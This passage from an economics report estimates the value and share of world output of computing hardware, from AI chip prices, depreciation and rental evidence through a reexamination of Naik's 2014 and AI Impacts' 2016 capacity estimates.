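| 8-bit, tensor cores with sparsity | 3,958 | $0.0086 |

At 32 bits on ordinary circuits, the price fell from $3 in 2015 to $0.51 in 2022, a factor of six. The remaining factor of thirty comes from comparing different arithmetic on the same chip. Moving 32-bit work to the tensor cores, which round the numbers before multiplying them, makes it 7.4 times faster. Using 8 bits instead of 32 makes it another four times faster.

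Even the factor of six probably overstates how much cheaper 32-bit arithmetic became. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports a seventeenfold gain in computation per dollar from the P100 to the H100, which implies that the $5,700 P100 performed about 20 trillion operations per second at its fastest. If 32-bit arithmetic ran at half that speed, it cost about $0.58 per GFLOPS, only slightly more than on the H100 six years later. Nearly all of the seventeenfold gain would then have come from tensor cores and shorter numbers.

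The $3 figure was therefore probably too high for peak speed even in 2015. AI Impacts found a Wikipedia list with a price for that year less than a tenth of its own. It spent about half an hour trying to substantiate the lower price, failed, and kept its own.

Whether the gain from tensor cores counts as a real price fall depends on the work. AI developers can use almost all of it, because neural networks consist largely of the matrix multiplications that tensor cores perform and work well with short numbers. A scientist whose program needs 64-bit numbers gets at most 67 TFLOPS from the same $34,000 chip, so she pays thirty times as much per operation.

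The 3 × 10^22 figure counts 8-bit operations, so only the 8-bit price without sparsity gives a sensible value. The 32-bit price of $0.51 gives $15 trillion, the cost of the 450 million H100s needed to reach 3 × 10^22 on 32-bit numbers with ordinary circuits. AI Impacts' total of 4 × 10^21 FLOPS for early 2023 counts mostly 32-bit operations, so applying the H100's 8-bit price to it would make the opposite mistake and value all the world's GPUs at that time at only $68 billion.

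### How fast the price falls

Prices per operation fall so quickly that a figure from a few years ago can be wrong by a large factor. The longest record is from Nordhaus, an economist who collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation in the 19th century to the computers of 2006. He measured how quickly each device completed standard tasks, from adding numbers on early machines to running modern test programs, and linked the measures into one series. His costs include running the machines as well as buying them, so the series is better for trends than for valuing a stock of hardware.

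The cost of computing fell slowly before the Second World War. Since about 1944, when Nordhaus dates the break, it has fallen quickly in every decade, though at very different rates. The table converts his logarithmic rates into yearly percentage falls and shows how much a three-year-old price would overstate the value of hardware.

| Source of the trend | Period | Fall in price per year | Overvaluation from a three-year-old price |
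|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1945–1955 | 36% | 3.9 times |
| Nordhaus | 1975–1985 | 19% | 1.9 times |
| Nordhaus | 1985–1995 | 52% | 9.3 times |
| Nordhaus | 1995–2006 | 46% | 6.2 times |
| US index for computers and peripherals | 1990–2004 | 16% | 1.7 times |
| US index for personal computers and workstations | 1993–2004 | 27% | 2.5 times |
| AI Impacts, cheapest 32-bit hardware | 2011–2017 | 13% to 21% | 1.5 to 2 times |
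| Epoch AI, average AI chip | 2023–2025 | 33% | 3.3 times |

The official US price indexes, which Nordhaus quotes, fall much more slowly than his own series. His price per operation fell by a factor of about a thousand between 1990 and 2002. If prices had fallen at the rate of the official index for computers and peripherals from 1990 to 2004, they would have dropped by a factor of only eight or nine in twelve years.

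He gives two reasons for the gap. Statisticians adjusted the official indexes for a computer's components and features, such as memory and disk size, without measuring its performance directly. Computers also came to do much more than calculate, and the prices of drives, ports and software fell more slowly than the price of processing. His price per operation is the right kind of measure for turning a count of operations into dollars, while an official index is better for adjusting the value of whole machines.

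The choice of test also matters. Nordhaus compared 30 personal computers released between December 1998 and November 1999. Performance per dollar rose 46% a year on one popular test and 27% on another, and the tests' publishers could not explain the difference. AI Impacts quotes an analysis by Sandberg and Bostrom in which MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and FLOPS per dollar every 7.7 years. Such gaps compound, so after 40 years at those rates the two measures would differ by a factor of about 90.

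Comparing prices from different dates can also exaggerate the difference between two kinds of machine. Nordhaus found that an IBM supercomputer at its 2002 price cost about 34 times as much per operation as a Dell personal computer at its 2004 price. At his rate of decline for the period, prices fell by a factor of 3.4 in two years, so the supercomputer probably cost closer to ten times as much per operation as a personal computer of the same year.

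Epoch AI found that the performance an average dollar bought in AI chips rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Extrapolating from the first half of the period would have badly overestimated the price of computing at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's use of bit-operations removes most, but not all, of the effect of precision. The GB300 costs about 16% more than the GB200, and Epoch AI's sales data count each as 2.5 H100s by 8-bit speed, so the GB300 is the worse buy on that measure. But it provides a third more bit-operations per dollar, presumably because it is especially fast on 4-bit numbers. Part of the recent gain is therefore available only to developers who can work with 4-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI, there is little or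 no room to make numbers shorter, so future falls in the price per operation will have to come from better or cheaper chips.

### Prices and the shares they give

The table applies these prices to two years. For 2007 it uses that year's GWP of $66 trillion. For the AI chips it holds capacity fixed at 3 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second and uses the 2026 GWP of $128 trillion, so only the price changes from row to row.

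The values for AI chips range from $38 billion to $90 trillion, a factor of more than 2,000. Most of that range comes from avoidable mistakes, such as using an old price or a price for a different kind of arithmetic. The prices buyers paid for Nvidia chips, applied at the right precision, give a share of between about 0.17% and 0.4% of world output. These prices are mostly for chips alone, and pricing complete servers would raise the H100 values based on the $25,000 average by about 40%.

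| Hardware | Price assumed | Value | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computers, 2007 | Half a cent per MIPS | $1 trillion | 1.5% |
| General-purpose computers, 2007 | Half a cent per MIPS | $32 billion | 0.05% |
| General-purpose computers, 2007 | 7 to 13 cents per MIPS, from sales | $460 billion to $840 billion | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| AI chips | $3 per GFLOPS, from 2015 | $90 trillion | 70% |
| AI chips | H100 at $34,000, 32-bit on ordinary circuits | $15 trillion | 12% |
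| AI chips | H100 at $34,000, 32-bit on tensor cores | $2.1 trillion | 1.6% |
| AI chips | H100 at $34,000, 8-bit | $515 billion | 0.40% |
| AI chips | H100 at $25,000, the average from Nvidia's round figures | $380 billion | 0.30% |
| AI chips | B200 at $37,000 | $220 billion | 0.17% |
| AI chips | Average chip bought in late 2025, by bit-operations | $170 billion | 0.13% |
| AI chips | TPU v6e at Google's cost | $66 billion | 0.05% |
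| AI chips | B200 at production cost | $38 billion | 0.03% |

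## Valuing hardware from what was spent on it

Another way to value hardware, which doesn't require a price per operation, is to add up what buyers paid for it and subtract what has since worn out or lost value. Economists call this the perpetual inventory method, and statistical agencies in most rich countries use it to value machinery and buildings. Errors are most likely to come from the spending records and from the assumed speed at which old machines lose value.

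### From purchases to a stock

Suppose hardware loses a fraction d of its value each year. A dollar spent k years ago then counts for (1 − d)^k dollars today. If spending has grown at a steady yearly rate g and is now I, buyers spent I ÷ (1 + g)^k in that earlier year. Adding up all the years gives the value of the stock, V:

**V = I + I × (1 − d)/(1 + g) + I × [(1 − d)/(1 + g)]² + …**

Each term equals the one before it times (1 − d)/(1 + g), so this is a geometric series, and its sum is

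**V = I × (1 + g) ÷ (g + d)**

A simpler rule is to count machines at full value for a fixed number of years and at nothing after that. With a three-year life, the stock is worth what was spent on hardware over the last three years. That is 3 times current yearly spending if spending is flat, and 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 times if it doubles every year. The table gives the stock's value as a multiple of current yearly spending under both rules.

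| Yearly growth in spending | Three-year life | Six-year life | 30% of value lost a year | 50% of value lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 6.00 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 2.53 | 3.99 | 2.40 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 2.11 | 2.74 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.54 | 1.33 |

In every column, the stock per dollar of current spending falls as growth rises, because the stock includes purchases from earlier years, and faster growth makes those purchases smaller relative to current spending.

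Fast growth in spending also makes the assumed life of hardware less important. Doubling that life from three years to six doubles the stock when spending is flat, but adds only 12.5% when spending doubles every year. The assumed life becomes more important again when a boom ends. If spending doubles every year and then levels off, a stock with a three-year life keeps growing for two more years, by 71% in total.

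### US business computers, 2023 to 2025

Private US businesses bought $149.1 billion of computers and peripheral equipment in 2023, $178.7 billion in 2024 and $270.7 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private fixed investment*, a series in the US national accounts. If this equipment lasts three years, the stock at the end of 2025 was worth $599 billion at cost, or 2.2 times that year's purchases.

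Treating hardware as losing value gradually requires an annual rate of loss. For most equipment, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates this by dividing a number called the declining-balance rate by the service life. *BEA Depreciation Estimates* gives 1.65 as the default declining-balance rate for equipment, so a life of 5.5 years means losing 30% of value a year, and a life of 3.3 years means losing 50%. The bureau's annual rate of loss for office and accounting equipment is 31%. Applied to all purchases since 1959, a 30% annual loss gives a stock worth $624 billion, and a 50% loss gives $434 billion.

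With 2025's growth of 51% and a 30% loss, the steady-growth formula gives $503 billion. This is about a fifth too low, because spending had grown much more slowly before 2025 and fell in 2023. Adding up the purchases year by year is safer when growth has just changed.

These totals also count all of 2025's purchases at full value, although some of the machines were nearly a year old by December. For most assets, the bureau deducts half a year's loss of value from new purchases. Doing the same here lowers the two estimates to $530 billion and $326 billion.

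Official figures for the stock of all equipment provide a rough check. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* put the net stock of equipment in the whole economy at $10.8 trillion at the end of 2024. With a 30% yearly loss and no half-year deduction, business computers were worth $505 billion then, a little under 5% of the total. That share is plausible, but the total also includes aircraft, trucks and machine tools, so it can't confirm the figure for computers. A closer comparison requires the bureau's treatment of computers, which differs from its treatment of other equipment.

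### Revaluing old machines at current prices

Statistical agencies value official net stocks at replacement cost, which they call current cost. To calculate this, they divide each year's purchases by that year's price index, which turns dollars into a quantity of computers. They then reduce that quantity to account for age and multiply what is left by the current price index.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* for computers fell from 317 in 2000 to 203 in 2003, so the computers that businesses bought for $103 billion in 2000 would have cost $66 billion in 2003, before any deduction for age.

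The same index fell from 813,997 in 1959 to 108 in 2010 and was still at 104 in 2025. Revaluation therefore mattered a great deal until about 2010 and has mattered little since. At the end of 2000, the last three years' purchases had cost $288 billion and were worth $248 billion at that year's prices. At the end of 2025, the last three years' purchases had cost $599 billion and were worth $604 billion. Prices have begun to rise, with the Bureau of Economic Analysis's quarterly index up 3.3% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

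The bureau has data on the prices of used computers, so it deducts for age using a separate schedule for each type of machine instead of a constant rate. According to *Depreciation Schedules for Autos, Computers, and Computer Peripherals*, a mainframe installed between 1980 and 1994 kept 49% of the price of a new one after three years and 17% after five. A personal computer kept 87% after three years and 53% after five.

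These percentages look high because they compare the price of a used machine with the current price of a new one. The price index accounts separately for the fall in the price of new computers. The drop in a particular machine's price since its owner bought it already includes both effects, so revaluing the result with the index would deduct the fall in new-computer prices twice.

Hardware bought in the US would be worth $540 billion if it ages like mainframes and $875 billion if it ages like personal computers. These estimates come from applying the two schedules to US purchases, revaluing them and treating 2025's purchases as one year old. They only approximate the official method. The schedules are also old, and AI chips may not lose value like either type of machine.

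The choice of price index matters more for AI hardware than for other computers. The official index has barely moved, but Epoch AI's figure of 49% more performance per dollar each year implies that AI chip prices fell quickly for a given level of performance. If prices for all US business computers had fallen at that rate, the last three years' purchases would have been worth $457 billion at the end of 2025, 24% less than with the official index. The true effect is smaller because many of the purchases were ordinary servers and office computers.

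### How long the machines last

Much of the evidence on how long GPUs survive comes from supercomputers. Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 18,688 GPUs and ran for nearly seven years. Its engineers reworked the GPUs three times, twice because of the mechanical assembly and once because of the circuit boards.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation and reports that reliability depended strongly on cooling. GPUs far from the cool air failed more often, as did those that the scheduling software used to fill gaps between other jobs. Min et al. (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, describe records for more than 30,000 Titan GPUs, which implies at least 11,000 replacements. A machine can therefore outlast many of its chips, and its purchase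 price does not cover all that its owner spends to keep it running.

Newer chips appear to fail much less often. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from Delta, a supercomputer at a US university centre, where staff replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The H100 rate is based on only two cards replaced over 146 days, so it is very uncertain and doesn't measure wear after several years.

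A much higher figure, about 9% a year, comes from Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions to the training run, and that a restart resolves most memory errors. Cloud companies rented out Nvidia's K80 for about seven years and its V100 for eight. Zeoli reports that chip failure was not the reason they retired either model.

The hardware lifetimes that companies use in their accounts are somewhat shorter. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper 2026) reports that large cloud companies once commonly depreciated servers over three or four years and now use five or six. In January 2025 Amazon cut the life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham 2025) quotes the company's explanation that technology was developing faster. The same month, Meta extended the life of most of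 its servers to 5.5 years, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

Assuming that computers last five years rather than six makes only a small difference to their estimated value. If US businesses had written off all their computers in equal yearly amounts, with half a year's charge in the year of purchase, using a five-year life instead of a six-year one would have lowered the computers' book value at the end of 2025 by 13%. Using a three-year life instead of a six-year one would have lowered it by 42%.

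### The dispute over depreciation

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by depreciating servers too slowly. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to *The Useful Life Question*, he named Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle, and expected the practice to overstate 2028 earnings by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta.

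Cooper is not persuaded that the useful lives the companies assign to their equipment are unreasonable. Accounting rules define an asset's life as the period over which its owner expects to use it, so two companies with different replacement plans can properly report different lives for the same type of server. A company that plans to sell a server after three years should also deduct the expected sale price before spreading the cost, which narrows the gap in yearly charges. And a company that assumes too long a life must eventually report the loss. Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it retired early.

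The argument matters much more for profits than for the hardware share. Depreciation that a company does not charge stays in the book value of its assets, so if Burry is right, the five companies' books would overstate the value of their equipment by about $176 billion at the end of 2028, or 0.14% of 2026 GWP.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define the end of a chip's life. According to Fortune (2026), an analyst named Brightman considers hardware obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital. By that test, he says, AI hardware lasts much less than the five or six years used in company accounts.

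This is a reasonable test of whether the purchase was a good investment, but it does not show when the machine leaves the installed stock. Once a company has paid for a chip, keeping it running is worthwhile as long as the revenue it brings in exceeds its running costs, unless the company can use the power and space more profitably.

Rajgopal (2026) makes a similar distinction in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*. He argues that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. Evidence that GPUs last eight years therefore isn't enough to determine what they are worth in their sixth year.

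### Rents and resale prices

Rents give better evidence of value, because a buyer of a used chip pays for the income it will earn. The A100 has the longest rental record of the chips in wide use. Amazon rented it for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Zeoli estimates that running one costs about $0.40 an hour in power and data-centre space, so a six-year-old A100 still earns well over twice its running cost.

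The H100's rent has been much less steady. It was above $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. One-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 by October 2025 and risen to $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the transaction price in mid-October at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53, so an estimate based on advertised prices would overstate rents by 29%. The rent lost most of its value in two years and then rose again, so no constant rate of loss fits it.

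These rents can also be used to test whether a six-year life is reasonable. Zeoli's example is an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. At 70% use and a rent of $2.35 an hour, it earns about $12,000 a year after running costs. If its rent falls by 18% a year, as the A100's did, it will earn a total of about $28,600 over its fourth, fifth and sixth years. Discounted at an assumed 15% a year, those earnings are worth about $22,000 at the end of the third year, when the chip's book value is $20,000. Today's rents therefore roughly support a six-year life for this chip, but the rents of October 2025 would not have.

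The same chip earned $32,500 in its first year and $17,800 in its second, which together make up about half of Zeoli's six-year total of $101,000. Deducting an equal amount each year ignores this decline in earnings, so it overstates the value of young chips even when the assumed life is right. For a fleet as young as today's, that error can matter more than whether the assumed life is five years or six.

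Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is small and that its prices swing with shortages and gluts. Prices are also a weak guide to the worth of specialised hardware, such as the chips Meta uses to rank advertisements, because few other companies need it.

Ordinary business computers have a more established used market, and tax officials track it. The Sacramento County Assessor's *2025 Schedule of Percentages Applied to Historical Costs* (2025) uses market data to value computers for the county's property tax. It puts those acquired in 2024 at 54% or 73% of their original cost, those from 2023 at 39% or 47%, and those from 2022 at 24% or 30%. Because these percentages apply to the original cost, they already include the fall in the price of new machines. At those rates, the US computers that cost $599 billion from 2023 to 2025 would have been worth about half that at the end of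 2025.

| Treatment of US business purchases | Value at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Full cost, six-year life | $1,032 billion |
| Official schedule for personal computers, revalued | $875 billion |
| 30% of value lost a year | $624 billion |
| Full cost, three-year life | $599 billion |
| Equal yearly deductions over six years | $583 billion |
| Official schedule for mainframes, revalued | $540 billion |
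| 50% of value lost a year | $434 billion |
| Equal yearly deductions over three years | $340 billion |
| Sacramento County's percentages, last three years' purchases only | $252 billion to $326 billion |

The values for this one group of owners range from 0.2% to 0.8% of 2026 GWP. More evidence could not fully close this gap of about a factor of four, because some of it is the difference between cost and market value. The uncertainty is still large, but it is far smaller than the uncertainty from choosing a price per operation.

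### Where spending records mislead

The method multiplies any error in the spending figures. When a market research firm starts counting more kinds of equipment, the false jump in spending also distorts the growth rate. Statista's figure rose from $418 billion in 2012 to $987 billion in 2013. An analyst who took that rise at face value would calculate growth of 136%, and the steady-growth formula with a 30% yearly loss would value the stock at $1.4 trillion. If spending by the wider definition had really grown by 5%, the same formula would give $3 trillion. The change of definition would have raised the spending figure but cut the estimated value of the stock by more than half.

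Adding up the revenues of different companies can count the same chip twice. Nvidia sells a GPU to a server maker such as Dell, which sells a server containing it to a cloud company, so both companies' revenues include the price of the GPU. If the server costs 38% more than its GPUs, as in one breakdown that Epoch AI cites, the cloud company pays $138 for every $100 of GPUs, but Nvidia's and Dell's revenues add up to $238, 72% more than the cloud company spent.

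Subtracting all of Nvidia's revenue from the total would not correct the double counting, because it would also remove Nvidia's sales of complete servers. Epoch AI quotes a 2023 estimate that these servers brought in about 20% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Investment statistics avoid double counting by including only the final buyer's purchase.

Investment statistics leave out computers that households buy, because national accounts treat a laptop bought for the home as consumption. The Federal Reserve's $10.8 trillion for equipment therefore excludes consumer durables, which are worth another $8.2 trillion and include cars and furniture as well as home computers. The US series on private investment also omits computers that governments buy, including those of the military and the postal service. A world estimate has to add household and government purchases, along with those of every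 other country.

Purchases also include equipment that is not yet running, which adds to the stock's value but not to its computing capacity. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, US businesses bought computers at a yearly rate of $325.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about $81 billion over the three months. If every machine takes three months to install, 14% of the $599 billion stock was not yet running at the end of the year. If every machine takes six months, the share would be 25%. These are upper limits, since an office computer can be in use within days.

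## Checking one method against the other: the estimates of 2014 to 2016

The best-documented use of a price to catch a bad estimate of computing capacity involved a 2014 guess at the total capacity of the world's computers. The estimate that replaced the guess also contained errors.

### Naik's guess and where it may have come from

In February 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published research notes by Vipul Naik on who has the world's computing capacity. MIRI wanted to know how quickly a government could expand its computing to build human-level AI, and how much capacity someone could gain by running existing computers at full speed. MIRI's *The world's distribution of computation (initial findings)* introduces the notes as a "quick and dirty" start for more thorough research.

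Naik guessed that the world's computers performed 0.1 to 10 zettaFLOPS, and that they could perform 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOPS if they all ran at full capacity. A zettaFLOPS is 10^21 FLOPS, so his range for capacity was 10^22 to 10^24 FLOPS. He called the figures a guesstimate and gave no derivation. He also said that the energy cost of running every machine at full capacity would be prohibitive.

The bottom of the range is easy to reproduce. The inventory by Hilbert and López put capacity at about 2 × 10^20 instructions per second in 2007, and application-specific capacity had been growing by 86% a year. Growth at that rate for seven more years would multiply the total by 77, to about 1.5 × 10^22 instructions per second in 2014.

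Reaching 10^24 by 2014 would have required growth of about 240% a year. The capacity of AI chips has grown almost that fast since 2022, rising 3.3-fold a year according to Epoch AI, but buyers achieved this by spending far more each year. Spending did not rise like that between 2007 and 2014. In 2012, the market research firm Gartner expected world hardware spending to rise by 3.4%, as IT Jungle (2012) reported.

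A misreading may explain the rest of the range. The inventory's figure for general-purpose computers, 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, is their installed capacity, but Naik describes it as the number they actually carried out. He may then have scaled it up to allow for idle machines. His range for capacity is exactly 100 times his range for use, which fits a claim he quotes from the futurist Ray Kurzweil that home computers use 0.1% to 1% of their capacity. If he made this mistake, his range for use, 0.1 to 10 zettaFLOPS, was really an estimate of capacity, and his range for capacity, 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOPS, was 100 times too high.

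Another passage in the notes supports a lower figure. In it, Naik estimated that general-purpose capacity had grown to between 15 and 50 times its 2007 level, or roughly 1 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^20 operations per second. If general-purpose computers still provided 3% of the total, as in 2007, all computers together could perform 3 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 operations per second, and only the top of that range reaches his lower bound.

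A later device count could have settled the matter, but the update to 2014 that Hilbert describes in *Information & Communication Quantity* covers storage and communication, not computing.

### Grace's puzzle

Grace (2016), in *Mysteries of global hardware*, updated Naik's range and estimated the hardware's value. Capacity growing 85% a year would have roughly tripled in two years, to between 3 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^24 FLOPS. At $3 per GFLOPS, this hardware would have been worth $100 trillion to $10,000 trillion. Credit Suisse estimated the world's total wealth at about $250 trillion, so computers would have made up between 40% and 4,000% of it.

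AI Impacts did a yearly version of the calculation with Naik's original range. At $1 per GFLOPS per year, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOPS would cost $10 trillion to $1,000 trillion a year, or 13% to 1,300% of a GWP of about $80 trillion. The top of the range is impossible, and the bottom is only slightly above the 10% that AI Impacts considers implausible.

The low end looks worse if capacity was growing by 86% a year, because 46% of that capacity would then be less than a year old. Buying this new capacity, 4.6 × 10^21 FLOPS, at $3 per GFLOPS would cost about $14 trillion, or 17% of GWP, even without replacing scrapped machines. Spreading the cost evenly over three years understates annual spending when the stock is growing quickly.

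Grace looked for the error in each input. She thought it unlikely that most of the world's computing was in large projects that paid much less than $3 per GFLOPS, because her price data included supercomputers, and Titan did not seem cheaper per operation than the processors inside it. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* gives Titan's cost as about $97 million for 17.6 million GFLOPS, or $5.51 per GFLOPS, compared with $3.22 to $4.17 for the combinations of CPU and GPU that AI Impacts examined.

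The figure for world wealth could also have been wrong, but comparing the yearly cost with GWP gave a similar anomaly. AI Impacts considered whether machines last far longer than three years, which would lower the yearly cost. It concluded that old machines could not matter much if capacity was growing quickly, since all the capacity that existed in 2007 was only 0.02% to 2% of Naik's estimate.

That left the estimate of capacity, which Grace thought was too high because the world did not seem to spend nearly enough to buy so much hardware. A reader then asked whether the discrepancy already existed in 2007. Grace's valuation for that year, 1.5% of GWP, suggested that it did not, so the most likely source of the error was the growth Naik had assumed after 2007.

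### The replacement estimate

AI Impacts (2016) made a new estimate from spending. It put hardware purchases in 2015 at $300 billion to $1,500 billion, which would buy 1 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOPS at $3 per GFLOPS. Assuming equal purchases in each of the two previous years, it estimated a stock of 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPS.

AI Impacts then lowered the bottom of the range by a factor of four, to 7.5 × 10^19 FLOPS, mainly because purchases had probably been growing and many buyers paid more than the lowest price. But this was less than the 2007 inventory, and the world's capacity was unlikely to have shrunk, so AI Impacts raised the bottom to 2 × 10^20. The final range, 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPS, was 2% to 15% of Naik's lower bound. AI Impacts put the corresponding share of GWP at 0.3% to 1.9%. If this range is right, capacity growth slowed after 2007 for unexplained reasons.

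AI Impacts did not test this share further, but its inputs are enough to do so. The share is based on a yearly cost. At the full $3, the same machines were worth $600 billion to $4.5 trillion, or about 0.75% to 5.6% of GWP.

The upper figure of 1.9% is AI Impacts' assumed spending of $1,500 billion a year divided by world output of $80 trillion. Multiplying the capacity of 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPS by $1 per GFLOPS per year gives back that spending, so the price per operation has no effect on the result.

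The lower figure, 2 × 10^20 FLOPS, contradicts the spending assumption because that capacity costs $200 billion a year, a third less than the lowest spending AI Impacts considered. If the world spent $300 billion a year for three years and ended up with only 2 × 10^20 FLOPS, buyers paid an average of $4.50 per GFLOPS, and the stock cost $900 billion, or 1.1% of GWP. A range consistent with the assumed spending would be 0.4% to 1.9% of GWP as a yearly cost and 1.1% to 5.6% as a stock.

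### What the world spent in 2015

The share therefore depends on how much the world spent on hardware, and the estimates AI Impacts collected varied widely. All were below $1,500 billion. The highest was $1,075 billion for 2015, which Statista's *Forecasted growth of worldwide information technology (IT) hardware spending* (2016) attributes to the market research firm IDC.

IDC's broad definition of hardware includes telecom hardware, which together with smartphones accounts for more than half of the total, according to APMdigest's *Worldwide IT Spending Will Reach $2.8 Trillion in 2019*. Without the two, the 2015 figure would be less than $540 billion.

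Statista's figure more than doubled between 2012 and 2013, probably because Statista took the two years from firms that define hardware differently. Its $418 billion for 2012 almost equals Gartner's forecast of $420 billion for that year, which covered personal computers, tablets, servers, storage and networking equipment. IT Jungle reported that Gartner counted another $377 billion of telecom equipment separately.

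Gartner (2016) later put 2015 spending at $171 billion for data centre systems and $662 billion for devices, a category that includes phones and personal computers. The total of $833 billion was 1.1% of that year's world output of $74.3 trillion (World Bank data, from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*).

Gartner's growth rates imply that the same two categories came to about $860 billion in 2014. If 2013 was similar and hardware lasts three years, the stock at the end of 2015 had cost about $2.5 trillion, or 3.4% of GWP. This is a better estimate than either end of AI Impacts' range, because it comes from one firm's figures for one set of products. It is still on the high side for computing hardware, because it includes the screens, cameras and radios in phones.

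### Retesting Naik at a lower price

The $3 price was doubtful. In November 2017 AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* put the likely price of 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs at $0.03 to $0.30 per GFLOPS, a tenth to a hundredth of its 2015 figure. AI Impacts did not believe prices had fallen so far in two years and attributed the difference to "error and noise", but it still could not rule out a price as high as $3. On its page about 2015 prices, AI Impacts also notes that, in data it gathered later, prices appear to have been below $1 since 2008.

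Some of the gap arises because AI Impacts based its 2015 prices on speeds from benchmark tests, mostly of 64-bit arithmetic, while the later GPU prices were based on theoretical peak speeds. For 64-bit arithmetic at peak speed, the 2017 price was $0.30 to $0.80.

The table applies the old and new prices to both ends of Naik's original range, assuming a GWP of $80 trillion and a three-year life.

| Capacity (FLOPS) | Price per GFLOPS | Value of the stock | Stock as a share of GWP | Yearly cost as a share of GWP |
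|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | $3 | $30 trillion | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 10^22 | $0.30 | $3 trillion | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| 10^22 | $0.03 | $300 billion | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10^24 | $3 | $3,000 trillion | 3,750% | 1,250% |
| 10^24 | $0.30 | $300 trillion | 375% | 125% |
| 10^24 | $0.03 | $30 trillion | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The hardware implied by the top of Naik's range would cost more than 10% of GWP at every price, so Grace was right to reject that figure. At $0.30, the hardware implied by the bottom would cost well under 10%, so the 2016 argument did not disprove the low end.

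A lower price also undermines the replacement estimate. At $0.03 to $0.30 per GFLOPS, three years of spending at AI Impacts' rates would buy 3 × 10^21 to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOPS, which overlaps Naik's range. The true capacity must have been well below that, because most of the money went on phones, personal computers and servers rather than on the cheapest graphics cards. The lower end of the hardware share is also too low, because at $0.30 per GFLOPS the 2 × 10^20 FLOPS would have been worth $60 billion, less than a tenth of what the world spent in 2015 alone, according to Gartner's figures.

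Better evidence against the bottom of Naik's range came from the 2023 estimate by AI Impacts, which gave about 4 × 10^21 FLOPS for all GPUs and TPUs. Even its upper estimate of 7.8 × 10^21 was below Naik's minimum of 10^22 for 2014. That total leaves out ordinary processors and embedded chips, but they would have needed to add more than all the GPUs and TPUs did to bring the central estimate up to 10^22.

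Energy use provides a check that does not depend on prices. Titan drew about 10 megawatts to perform 1.76 × 10^16 FLOPS. At that efficiency, running 10^22 FLOPS all year would take about 50,000 terawatt-hours of electricity. Naik put the energy use of all the world's computing at roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, which would support an average of only 2 × 10^20 FLOPS at the same efficiency.

Naik's notes quote an estimate by Hilbert and López that personal computers use 6% to 9% of their capacity. If that held for all computers, the corresponding capacity would be 2 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^21. This estimate is rough because servers and supercomputers are busier than personal computers, and machines differ widely in how much energy they need per operation. It suggests that the true capacity was above AI Impacts' highest figure and below Naik's lowest.

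AI Impacts now warns that its page may have been inaccurate even for 2015, because of new information it has not yet added. It does not identify the information, but the revised price is an obvious candidate.

### Diagnosing a clash between two estimates

When two estimates of the world's hardware disagree, a few checks will usually find the cause. The quickest come first.

1. Convert both estimates to the same units. A reader of AI Impacts' page estimated that four billion personal computers could perform 1.2 × 10^19 FLOPS in 2021, but he took a teraFLOPS to be 10^9 FLOPS instead of 10^12. Correcting the slip raises his figure a thousandfold.

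2. Decide whether each figure is a stock or a flow. With a three-year life, the value of the machines is three times their yearly cost, which is enough to move a result across a 10% threshold.

3. List the machines and the kinds of work that each estimate covers. Naik quotes a claim from late 2013 that computers mining Bitcoin, a digital currency, performed 64 exaFLOPS, and calls it suspicious. Most were specialised chips that do no floating-point arithmetic. At $3 per GFLOPS they would have been worth $190 billion.

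4. Calculate the yearly growth needed to get from the last direct count to the newer estimate. Then ask whether spending and falling prices could together have produced it.

5. Repeat the calculation with a price ten times lower and ten times higher, and keep only the conclusions that hold at both.

Finishing the list of checks is worthwhile even if an early one resolves the discrepancy. In its research on hardware prices, AI Impacts found many mistakes by noticing unbelievable results and looking for their cause. It warned that the errors that remain after such a search are likely to favour results the researchers find believable.

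## How the share moved from the first computers to 2022

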